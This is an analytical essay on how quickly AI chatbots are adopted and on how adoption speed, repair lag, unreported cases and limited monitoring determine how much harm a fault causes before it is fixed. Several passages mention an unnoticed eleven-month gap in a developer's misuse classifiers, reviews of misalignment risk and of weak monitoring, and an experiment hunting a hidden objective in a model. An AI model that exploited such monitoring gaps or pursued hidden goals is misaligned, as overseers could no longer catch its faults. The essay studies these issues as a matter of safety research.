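*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that use of a new model on OpenRouter rises rapidly and levels off within weeks, and that some releases mainly draw new customers while others mainly take use from existing models. A larger follow-up, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mostly displaced older Sonnets, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without any immediate loss to other models. In the Norton–Bass model of successive generations, the Sonnets mostly drew on m₁, the old product's users, while the other two added to m₂, the users that only the new product attracts. The market also turns over quickly. The ten leading models in December 2025 had a fifth of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten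 months earlier.

This difference affects how well a developer can predict, on launch day, what people will ask a new model. Past conversations are a fair guide if the old model's users move to the new one, but a much worse guide if most of the users are new.

### How price changes the curve

The generalised Bass model lets a price cut speed up adoption but keeps the ceiling fixed. For a chatbot both should move. Let m(P) be the number of people who would ever use the product at price P, and let x be a factor that speeds up or slows down adoption. The equation becomes

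dN/dt = x(p + qN/m(P))(m(P) − N).

With the earlier values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year and x = 1, a product with 80 million users and a ceiling of 100 million gains about 6.7 million users a year and seems to have almost finished growing. If a price cut doubles x, the product gains 13.4 million a year but still stops at 100 million. If the cut instead doubles the ceiling, the product gains 21.8 million a year and has another 120 million people to reach. A safety team that had planned for a saturated market would then face one that was 40% full.

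If a company raises its price so far that m(P) falls below N, the last bracket in the equation becomes negative and people leave. Making the free version worse has a similar effect, because people get less for the same price.

No company has published m(P) for a chatbot. ChatGPT's 100 million subscribers are about 8% of its 1.2 billion weekly users, which suggests that a version without free access would have far fewer users. But more than 8% would stay, because some people who now use the free version would pay if they had to.

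Serving free users costs money. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the pricing of AI models, explains that each answer uses processors, memory and energy, whereas an e-book costs almost nothing to copy. Because tokens can't be stored or resold, a company can give them to some people for free and charge others.

A company that offers a product for free can sell advertising, hope that enough people upgrade, or rely on investors to cover the cost for a while. Another firm can also pay, as when a phone operator includes an AI subscription in its contracts. The customer then sees no separate price, and the user count can jump when the deal starts and drop when it ends. Rijo quotes Pichai describing Google's approach to AI in Search as building the experience first, "followed by monetization". Under that approach, price does little to limit a product's spread in its first months, because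 the company isn't yet trying to earn money from it.

Free access can also change what people use a model for. Through most of 2025, programming often made up more than 80% of the weekly use of xAI's models on OpenRouter. In late November the share of role-play, academic and other uses rose noticeably, just as xAI began to offer a model free through some consumer apps. *State of AI* attributes the change to an influx of people who weren't developers. The timing is consistent with that, but the study didn't follow individual users. A safety team that had spent months monitoring programmers would have learned little about how the same model behaves in role-play, for example with a lonely teenager.

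### How much use responds to price

Demirer and colleagues found that models as good as the best of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper by late 2025. A company that paid $10 for a million tokens from the best model of 2023 could then buy the same quality for about a cent. Yet the average price that customers paid per token stayed about the same, because they moved to better models. Falling prices therefore helped new models spread among existing customers, which an adoption count doesn't show.

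Economists measure how use responds to price with an elasticity, the percentage increase in use that follows a 1% price cut. If the elasticity ε is constant, use is proportional to P^(−ε), where P is the price. With an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price multiplies use by 2.14 and raises total spending by 7%. With an elasticity of 0.9, it multiplies use by 1.87 and lowers total spending by 7%. The Jevons paradox requires an elasticity above one. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

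Demirer and colleagues estimated short-run elasticities just above one. Their best evidence comes from open-weight models that several companies host at different prices. When a host changed its price from one day to the next, the researchers could see how its use changed while the model stayed the same. Some of that response must come from customers switching hosts, which doesn't increase total use. The elasticity of the whole market is therefore probably lower, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. The elasticity could be larger over several years, because firms need time to invent and build products that only cheap tokens make possible.

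*State of AI* found that cheaper kinds of use, such as role-play and programming, often had the highest volume. Low prices may have encouraged this use, but the study didn't try to establish the cause, and technology questions had high volume despite being by far the most expensive. Price clearly isn't the only factor, since open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores but never reached 30% of the tokens in Demirer and colleagues' data.

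All these estimates come from businesses and programmers who pay by the token. They can't simply be extended to a free consumer app, because the constant-elasticity formula predicts infinite use at a price of zero. In practice, free users run out of time or interest, or reach the company's usage limit.

### Weaker models for free users

Most people who use AI don't use the best models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* describes a range of models in which the most expensive cost about 100 times as much as the cheapest and give more reliable answers. Google's more expensive Gemini subscriptions likewise include better models. From October 2026, people without a subscription get Flash-Lite, those on the cheapest paid plan also get Flash, and those on the two more expensive plans get Pro as well. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October, is available to consumers only on those two plans.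 Two weeks later, Google announced an even stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and initially restricted it to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders.

Paying customers don't always want the best model. Demirer and colleagues ranked all the tokens used on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure service by the quality of the model that produced them. Even the token at the 90th percentile came from a model well below the best one available. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play were content with much weaker ones.

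The number of people who use an assistant is therefore a poor guide to how many can use its maker's strongest model. Limiting that model to paying users gives a safety team some protection if a problem comes from a new capability, such as skill at finding security holes, because the first users are few. This protection is limited, because a criminal can easily pay for a subscription. If the problem is ordinary error, tiers make it worse, because the largest group gets the least reliable answers. A developer that tests its best model thoroughly and its lightest one briefly has its priorities wrong for ordinary errors, unless the lighter model's errors are also much less harmful.

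### Capacity, limits and regional delays

A company's computing capacity limits how many people can use its product. If its computers can process K tokens a day and each user needs u tokens a day, it can serve at most K/u users. Agents lower this limit because they use more tokens. If an agent user needs 50 times as many tokens as a chat user, computers that can serve 50 million chat users can serve only 1 million agent users.

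Capacity does seem to be scarce. The Decoder's *Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its planned investment for the year from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion and said that demand was still growing faster than investment. Scarcity would also explain why, in October, Google reduced what free users get, but Rijo found no reason for the change in Google's documentation, and Google may simply have wanted more people to pay.

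These limits ease quickly. The number of tokens Google's models process for outside developers and other direct customers rose from 7 billion to nearly 32 billion a minute in the year to autumn 2026. Companies are also reducing the computing power needed to serve each user. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, plans to make Muse ten times as efficient within a year, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). If he succeeds and people use Muse no more than they do now, the same computers could serve ten times as many of them. A chip shortage is an unreliable way for a team to keep a product small, because its own company is spending billions to end the shortage.

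Rate limits cap how many requests a person can make in an hour or a day, which lets a company spread its capacity over more people, each of whom uses the product less. These limits may reduce harms that develop through long sessions. They don't prevent a dangerous answer to someone's first question, and more people can receive such an answer if the company uses the spare capacity to admit more users.

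Companies also release products in some countries before others. Muse accounts were available first in the US and Canada, and Epoch AI notes that developers have limited some models to certain countries. A regional delay helps people elsewhere only if the first users find faults that would also affect them. If an agent handles English well but misreads payment requests in Portuguese, a year of trouble-free use in Canada would be little help to its first users in Brazil.

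## How adoption speed turns delay into harm

A regional delay or a chip shortage gives a developer more time to find and fix faults, and the value of that time depends on how many people use the product while a fault remains in it. A short calculation with invented inputs illustrates this. Several of its assumptions don't hold for real faults, but it shows which delays in fixing a fault do the most harm.

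### The formulas

Let h be the harm rate, meaning harmful events per user-week, and let U be the exposure so far, in user-weeks. The expected number of cases is then

harm = hU.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of failures in the same way, by multiplying the number of queries a model answers by its probability of failing. The result depends on what counts as a failure. In the study's tests, 6.1% of the replies from one model, GPT-OSS, were gibberish, so counting gibberish as a failure changes its failure rate a good deal.

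Suppose the developer recognises the problem after n cases. On average, that happens when exposure reaches

U* = n/h.

The fix takes effect L weeks later, where L is the repair lag. People keep using the product during those weeks, and how much this adds to exposure depends on the launch.

Take a product that starts with N₀ users and grows at a steady rate g, so that it has N₀e^(gt) users after t weeks. This suits the early part of a diffusion curve, before growth slows. Adding up the users over time gives

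U(t) = (N₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1).

The developer notices the fault at the time t* when this equals U*. Solving for t* gives

e^(gt*) = 1 + gU*/N₀, or t* = ln(1 + gU*/N₀)/g.

L weeks later, exposure is (N₀/g)(e^(gt*)e^(gL) − 1). Replacing e^(gt*) with the expression above gives

exposure at repair = U*e^(gL) + (N₀/g)(e^(gL) − 1).

A feature that a company pushes to M existing users is simpler. Everyone has it from the start, so U(t) = Mt and the developer notices at t* = U*/M. The repair then takes L weeks, during which M people use the feature, so

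exposure at repair = U* + ML.

### Earlier detection, more harm

Suppose a fault causes one case per million user-weeks, the developer needs ten cases to recognise it, and the repair takes eight weeks. U* is then 10 million user-weeks. Williams and colleagues also used a threshold of ten in their audit of ChatGPT conversations, assuming they would recognise any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. To be confident of getting at least ten cases, they needed the misbehaviour to be common enough to appear about 20 times on average.

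| Launch | Developer notices after | Cases by repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million users, no growth | 10 weeks | 18 |
| 1 million users, doubling every 26 weeks | 8.9 weeks | 21 |
| 1 million users, doubling every 8 weeks | 7.2 weeks | 32 |
| 1 million users, doubling every 4 weeks | 5.8 weeks | 57 |
| 1 million users, doubling every 2 weeks | 4.3 weeks | 203 |
| Pushed to 1 billion users | 1.7 hours | 8,010 |

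The developer of the pushed feature could notice the fault nearly 900 times sooner than that of the product that doubles every 26 weeks, yet the feature causes nearly 400 times as many cases. In both products, each user's weekly risk is one in a million, and ten cases occur before detection. The difference arises in the eight weeks after detection, when a billion people use the faulty feature and a little over a million use the slower-growing product.

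Faster adoption also leaves less time to respond. A developer that wants to fix a problem before 8 million people use the product has 78 weeks if the number of users doubles every 26 weeks. It has no time with the pushed feature, unless it releases it first to a small share of its users.

Detecting the fault sooner would make little difference for the pushed feature. If the developer recognised it from the first case, the total would fall from 8,010 cases to 8,001. Cutting the repair time to one week would reduce the total to 1,010, and cutting it to one day would reduce it to about 150. To match the slower product's 21 cases, the developer would have to finish the repair in under two hours. For the slower product, recognising the fault from the first case would reduce the total from 21 to 10, so better detection is well worth the investment there.

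Wide launches do better when the fault is extremely rare. With one case per billion user-weeks, the developer of the pushed feature would notice the fault after ten weeks, and there would be 18 cases by the time it was repaired. The slower product would take about four years to produce ten cases, and there would be 12 by the time of the repair. The wide launch would therefore reveal the fault almost four years earlier but lead to six more cases. A wide launch adds little harm if hML, the number of cases expected during the repair, is well below n. This is a good argument for launching widely if each case is a minor injury, but a poor one if each case could be a catastrophe.

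### What a clean test rules out

A developer might hope to avoid all this by testing the product on a small group first. If nobody in the group comes to harm, the *rule of three* gives the highest harm rate that is still plausible. When an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n,

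because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a clean test, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications at all.

If 10,000 people use a feature for a week and none are harmed, the test rules out only weekly harm rates above about 1 in 3,300. The feature could still harm anywhere from zero to about 300,000 people a week once it reached a billion users. The fault in the worked example, at one case per million user-weeks, would have about a 1% chance of appearing in such a test. The developer would need 3 million user-weeks without a case to rule it out.

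*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives such an answer once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly fail a test of 10,000 prompts. One that does so once in 10,000 will pass 37% of the time, and one that does so once in 100,000 will pass 90%. Kaur concludes that developers should publish the upper limit instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful answers.

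Even the limit of 3/n is often too low. Test writers produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur adjusts for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the size of each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, a test of 10,000 prompts is equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1 in 1,000.

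The limit also applies only to the kinds of prompts in the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The tests imitate attackers, and most users aren't attacking anything, so this difference isn't necessarily a defect. But it means a clean result is weak evidence about ordinary use.

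### Faults that only time reveals

Measuring exposure in user-weeks counts 52 people using a product for one week the same as one person using it for a year. This is reasonable for a dangerous answer to a single question, which a developer finds through volume of use, but not for a harm that builds up in one person over months. The 52 people may all stop using the product long before such a harm appears, and a developer can find it only by waiting.

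Suppose a feature harms one user in 10,000, but only after 26 weeks of use, and the repair again takes eight weeks. The slower product starts with 1 million users, and 100 of them are harmed when they reach week 26. By the time the fix arrives in week 34, everyone who joined in the first eight weeks has also used the product for 26 weeks, bringing the total to 124 cases. The product then has about 2.5 million users, and half of them joined late enough for the fix to protect them.

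If a company releases the same feature to a billion people at once, they all reach their 26th week together. The developer learns of the fault no earlier than before, from 100,000 cases, and the fix comes too late to help any of the original users. In reality, people would come to harm at different times, so there would be some warning. But slow adoption still has an advantage over a wide launch, because some people start much earlier than others and their experience can protect those who come later.

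Drug regulators set separate requirements for how many people take a drug in trials and for how long they take it. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening. It calls for about 1,500 people to take the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. Most side effects appear in the first few months, but some serious ones may appear only after six, so the guideline requires the year-long group. If none of those 100 people has a serious reaction, regulators can conclude only that the true rate over the year is probably no more than 3% (the rule of three). Trials under the guideline also aren't expected to find reactions that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

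Some effects of chatbots also seem to appear, or become more pronounced, only as people keep using them. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls these longitudinal effects, and its examples include emotional dependence, loss of skills and gradual changes in belief. A remark about feeling low may look unimportant in one conversation but be part of a worrying trend over many, which someone who checks each conversation separately will miss.

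Experiments offer some support for this. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a single conversation with a chatbot had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health, but after a month, people who had talked to it about emotional matters had relatively worse emotional health. The study suggests that they may have missed out on something more helpful rather than been harmed directly by the chatbot. Either way, a test of one conversation would have missed the effect.

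Longer studies are slow and lose many of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, but only 439 people answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected for the losses statistically, but the study still can't show whether the chatbots lowered people's well-being or whether unhappier people kept using them. By the time such a study is finished, the product may have changed several times.

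Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports of mental harm that a support group had collected from users and the people close to them. Among the 64 reports that gave a duration, the median was 12 months of chatbot use. That figure probably includes use after the harm began, so it probably overstates how long the harm took to develop. The reports came from people who chose to write to the group, so they can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. But they do suggest that a test lasting a few weeks could miss such harm.

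### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume a constant harm rate, but the rate can change even while the product keeps the same model. Williams and colleagues found that the frequency of misbehaviour in ChatGPT often varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model arrived, although OpenAI was also adjusting the model's instructions during those periods. New models can also change the rate sharply. Extremist content rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1.

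A falling harm rate doesn't guarantee less harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) estimates how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many the chatbot encouraged the person or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
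| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots became safer per conversation, but use tripled, so the number of harmful responses still rose by about two thirds. The totals are probably too high. They took their failure rates from OpenAI's tests on especially difficult conversations, then applied them to all conversations about the subject and to other companies' chatbots. The direction of the trend is more reliable but still uncertain. When they allowed for errors in their estimates, exposure rose while the harm rate fell in only 59% of their simulations.

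The formulas also assume that cases occur independently. Even if they do, the timing of the tenth case varies by chance. For the product that doubles every 26 weeks, it would fall between about 4.5 and 14 weeks after launch 95% of the time. The range is wider if cases come in clusters, for example because a harmful prompt circulates on social media.

When several apps use the same faulty model, the fault takes longer to recognise if each app's maker looks only at its own cases. Suppose ten equally popular apps use the model, and each maker needs ten cases to recognise the fault. There would typically be nearly 60 cases in total before any maker had seen ten. If the makers pooled their reports, they would recognise the fault after the first ten.

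Prompt reporting is probably the least realistic assumption. If people report only one case in 100, the developer receives ten reports after 1,000 cases. For the pushed feature, this delays detection from under two hours to one week and raises the total from 8,010 cases to 9,000. For the product that doubles every 26 weeks, it delays detection to more than two years and raises the total from 21 cases to about 1,250. Poor reporting therefore increases the total by a much larger proportion for the slow product, and a gradual launch loses much of its advantage if the developer doesn't hear from the first users.

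Late reports allow more harm when a product is widely used. Each week of delay adds 1,000 cases to the pushed feature's total. In Morrin and colleagues' survey, most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025, but the support group only began collecting reports in August. Some people may also be unable to report that they have been harmed. Relatives, partners and others wrote nearly half of the reports, and they were much more likely than users to say that the user no longer recognized how ill they were.

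Because many cases go unreported, a developer can't calculate h by dividing complaints by users. Drug regulators have the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, explains that official guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. If a side effect appears only after a drug is on sale, the guidance favours applying the rule of three to the number of people in the earlier trials. This can make the side effect look more common than it is, but a count of voluntary reports usually makes it look rarer, which is more dangerous.

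Early users may also differ from later ones. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial with real users can make tests more realistic but can't account for changes in use over time. Suppose the fault affects only teenagers, and none of them use the product in its first year. The slower product has 4 million users by the time the first cases can occur. If the harm rate from that point is the same as before, the repair comes after 48 cases instead of 21. The quiet first year would have made the product look safe, so the developer might have reduced its monitoring.

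Finally, the people harmed may not be users. Someone who loses money to a caller with a cloned voice may never have opened an AI product, so a count of user-weeks leaves them out. A single criminal can also target thousands of people, so the number of victims may grow quickly while the number of users hardly changes. For these harms, exposure should be the number of people criminals target, but criminals don't publish that number and failed attempts usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether deepfake scams were becoming more or less harmful per attempt. They could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only by using a much broader population than the people fraudsters had called.

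## Detecting problems while use is growing

Criminals hide their failed attempts, but the record of ordinary AI harms is incomplete too. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports a widely quoted count from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual compilation of data on AI. The index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of about 55% each year. Because the record is incomplete, this increase doesn't by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous.

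### What a rising count can mean

The number of incidents on record depends on how much people use AI, how often a given amount of use does harm, and how much of the harm anyone writes down:

recorded incidents = share recorded × harm rate × exposure.

The count of recorded harms grew by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025, but the count alone doesn't show whether the harm rate rose or fell. If exposure tripled and the share of harms recorded stayed the same, the harm rate fell by almost half. If journalists also became twice as likely to cover a given harm, the rate fell by about three quarters. But if exposure grew by only 20% and reporting didn't change, the rate rose by nearly 30%.

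Williams and Scurrell argue, almost certainly correctly, that the count is far too low, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of very serious harm. They also take the rise in the count as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make it safe, but that doesn't follow, because use grew too. ChatGPT's weekly users grew roughly eightfold between November 2023 and December 2025, while the yearly count of incidents grew 2.4 times. These figures don't give an incident rate, though, because the count includes incidents unrelated to ChatGPT, such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors and crashes of self-driving cars.

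What counts as one incident also varies. Mengesha and colleagues found that some entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, cover hundreds of cases of harm, while others cover only one.

### A method for separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues take their solution from epidemiology, which has long had to work with incomplete reports from populations of unknown size. The analyst first writes a question in a set form: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many of these harmful events happened in this period? The wording limits what the answer can show. For example, a question about suicide deaths among teenagers would exclude adults and nonfatal attempts, even where a chatbot had contributed in the same way. If many database entries match only part of the question, the question is probably too narrow.

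The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. A direct count from an authoritative source, such as a registry of drug side effects, is best. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources, known as proxies. If those are missing too, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate. This rule is sensible because people easily mistake a missing number for zero.

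The direction of the trends in exposure and in the harm rate then determines the class:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too flat or too uncertain, the question is unclassifiable.

Constant errors cancel out in a comparison of two periods, so a database that misses 90% of cases in both years still gives the right trend. The trend will be wrong if the share of missed cases changes, and it probably does change when a technology is spreading quickly and getting more press every month.

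### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example is the estimate for Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. A poor response here is one that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

No public source counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues used proxies. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers estimated how many people in the US use any chatbot each week from ChatGPT's weekly users, the roughly 18% of them who are in the US, and ChatGPT's share of visits to AI sites. Their estimate was 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They applied the 0.15% to every week of each year to get the totals of 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

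The estimates of reply quality are inferred from OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations about self-harm. By these estimates, about 40% of ChatGPT's replies were acceptable until July 2025, about 80% in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and about 92% in October, when it updated that model. That gives 2.4 million poor replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, or 0.60 and 0.33 per conversation. The trend counts as mitigating under this method because the harm rate fell while exposure rose.

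The annual totals hide a turning point. Their inputs can also be used to estimate single weeks:

| | US weekly users | Relevant conversations a week | Poor share | Poor responses a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 51,000 | 60% | 31,000 |
| July 2025 (interpolated) | about 165 million | about 250,000 | 60% | about 150,000 |
| December 2025 | 243 million | 365,000 | 8% | 29,000 |

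If these figures are right, poor responses increased nearly fivefold by July 2025 and were back to their starting level by December. Someone who compared annual totals in January 2026 would have concluded that the problem was growing, even though it had been shrinking for months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike and reversal within a period, so a year is too long a period for a product whose model can change overnight.

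The weakest step in these estimates is applying OpenAI's numbers to every other chatbot. ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so more of the total depended on that step. As of May 2026, Google had not published how many Gemini users have such conversations. If the other chatbots hadn't improved at all, and 60% of their replies were still poor at the end of 2025, there would have been about 5 million poor responses that year instead of 4 million, and about 100,000 a week in December instead of 29,000. The rate per conversation would still have fallen, to about 43%, so the "mitigating" label would still apply, but most of the steep fall in late 2025 would disappear.

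Averaging over all chatbots can also hide the people at greatest risk. Most of the well-known suicides in which a chatbot may have played a part involved teenagers. Services that let people talk to invented characters are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. The largest, Character.AI, had 45 million monthly users in 2025, too few to move the average much.

Several other assumptions are shaky. The 0.15% is a single measurement from late 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to both years, so their finding that exposure tripled only shows that use tripled. If the people who joined in 2025 were less likely than earlier users to raise the subject, exposure grew more slowly. The 60% failure rate for early 2024 comes from tests of GPT-4o, which OpenAI didn't release until May of that year. Chatbots also tend to do worse as a conversation gets longer, which a single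 failure rate doesn't account for.

In their simulations, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that their harm estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. Of the random draws, 58.6% came out as "mitigating", 9.8% as "escalating" and 31.6% as unclassifiable, so the harm rate fell in 86% of the classifiable draws. The stated margins would leave only about 4% of draws too flat to classify, so the tool presumably rejects the other unclassified draws for some other reason.

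These percentages depend on error margins that the researchers estimated only roughly. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a failure rate. An error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out of the harm rate, which makes the direction of the trend more certain than 58.6% suggests. Errors in the failure rates would not cancel out, and those rates are less reliable than the exposure estimates.

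### What each source of evidence misses

Finding a fault before an annual estimate would reveal it means relying on signals from the people and companies involved. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a review of how well this works. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops with experts from government, companies and universities.

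The company that runs a chatbot can see more of how it is used than anyone else, but human reviewers can't keep pace with a rapid rollout. Suppose they read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations a week and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident only that there are no more than about 300 bad conversations a week in a product with a million, or 300,000 in a product with a billion. Their chance of finding a fault of a given frequency is the same in both products, but a fault they miss does a thousand times more harm in the larger one.

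Growth also affects how often a company needs to check for problems. NIST (2026) listed how often to monitor as an open question. If use doubles every month, then at each quarterly review about seven eighths of all use to date will have happened since the previous one. It would make more sense to schedule a review after a set number of user-weeks than by the calendar, so that reviews come more often as the product grows.

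Automated monitors can read every conversation, but someone has to notice if they stop working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, describes a gap in the classifiers (automated filters) Anthropic uses against chemical and biological misuse. The gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. During those months, the lack of alarms was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

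Fewer than half of organisations actively check the AI systems they run for accuracy, drift and misuse, and only 9% of small firms do, according to industry figures that Williams and Scurrell cite. In medicine, where regulation is stricter, 9% of the AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after deployment. Some participants in NIST's workshops attributed the lack of monitoring to cost, since customers rarely pay extra for it.

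Even a diligent company sees only part of what happens. Its logs contain the chatbot's reply to a desperate user but not what the user did next, so Mengesha and colleagues counted poor responses rather than injuries. A company that supplies a model to others may not see how their applications use it, and it cannot see how people use an open-weight model on their own computers.

Users can report what is missing from the logs if they know they can and think it is worth the trouble. Rao and colleagues cite experts who expect people to ignore pop-up requests for feedback unless they are unhappy. There is also no central body to receive reports, and one workshop participant was unsure where to send a complaint about a model's behaviour as opposed to a security flaw. A company can still learn something from biased reports if the bias stays constant. But if a new feature reaches many older people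 who don't know about the feedback button, complaints per user will fall even if the feature is no safer.

News-based databases are open to everyone, but they contain only what journalists cover. They are more likely to include sudden, dramatic events that reach the English-language press than slow harms spread across many people. In December 2021, a voice assistant made the news by telling a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, but a teenager who gradually stops talking to friends is not an obvious news story.

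The self-harm study shows how little such databases can contribute to a count. Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries for 2024 in the AI Incident Database and twelve for 2025. The number of cases in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, but almost all of the increase came from two entries that covered large groups of people, one of them based on OpenAI's own statement about its users. In a second database, run by the OECD, matches rose from 8 to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, so the rise in matches mainly reflected press coverage.

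Surveys can reach people who would never contact a company or a journalist, and they are good at measuring exposure. In a December 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share in 2024. Only 15% of those users had used one from a healthcare provider. Surveys are much worse at measuring rare harm. A poll of 1,000 users would include only one or two who had talked to a chatbot about suicide that week, and they might not want to tell a stranger.

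Independent researchers could check companies' findings if they had the data. But activity logs often contain personal information that a company can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing the rest. Rao and colleagues illustrate how much access matters with an experiment in which several teams tried to discover a hidden objective built into a model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

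Two reviews of Anthropic illustrate the problem outside the laboratory. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their makers didn't intend. The reviewers, who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they gave less credit to the safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for no redactions.

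METR's staff had seen only Anthropic's internal report on that occasion. For a November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, they also saw extensive private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

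The redactions matter because the two organisations did not fully agree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't settle the disagreement without the redacted evidence. METR's greater access made its view better informed but harder for others to check. Both reviews concern rare, extreme risks, but a company that found a pattern of harmful replies in its product would have similar reasons to keep the details private.

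Courts can force companies to hand over internal documents, which no survey or database can do. But a lawsuit needs a serious injury and someone willing to sue, so courts rarely hear about small harms to many people, and a settlement may keep the evidence private. Lawsuits also reveal problems late, because they begin only after someone has been harmed.

### How long drug harms take to surface

Williams and Scurrell think the closest existing model for tracking AI harms that build up over time is the monitoring of drugs after approval, which relies on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected side effects.

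Regulators often act on a new drug's safety problems only years after approving it. In a 2017 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010. By early 2017, safety problems had led to a withdrawal, a boxed warning (the agency's strongest kind) or a public safety notice for 71 of them (32%). The median time from approval to the first of these actions was 4.2 years. ChatGPT will reach that age in February 2027. The 4.2 years include the time regulators took to investigate and decide, so someone will often have suspected a problem earlier.

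The painkiller Vioxx shows why some harms take so long to detect. It went on sale in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Older people have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor who saw one in a patient on Vioxx couldn't tell whether the drug had caused it. A trial in 2000 raised suspicions, but the decisive evidence came from a later placebo-controlled trial, in which the difference in risk appeared only after about 18 months of use.

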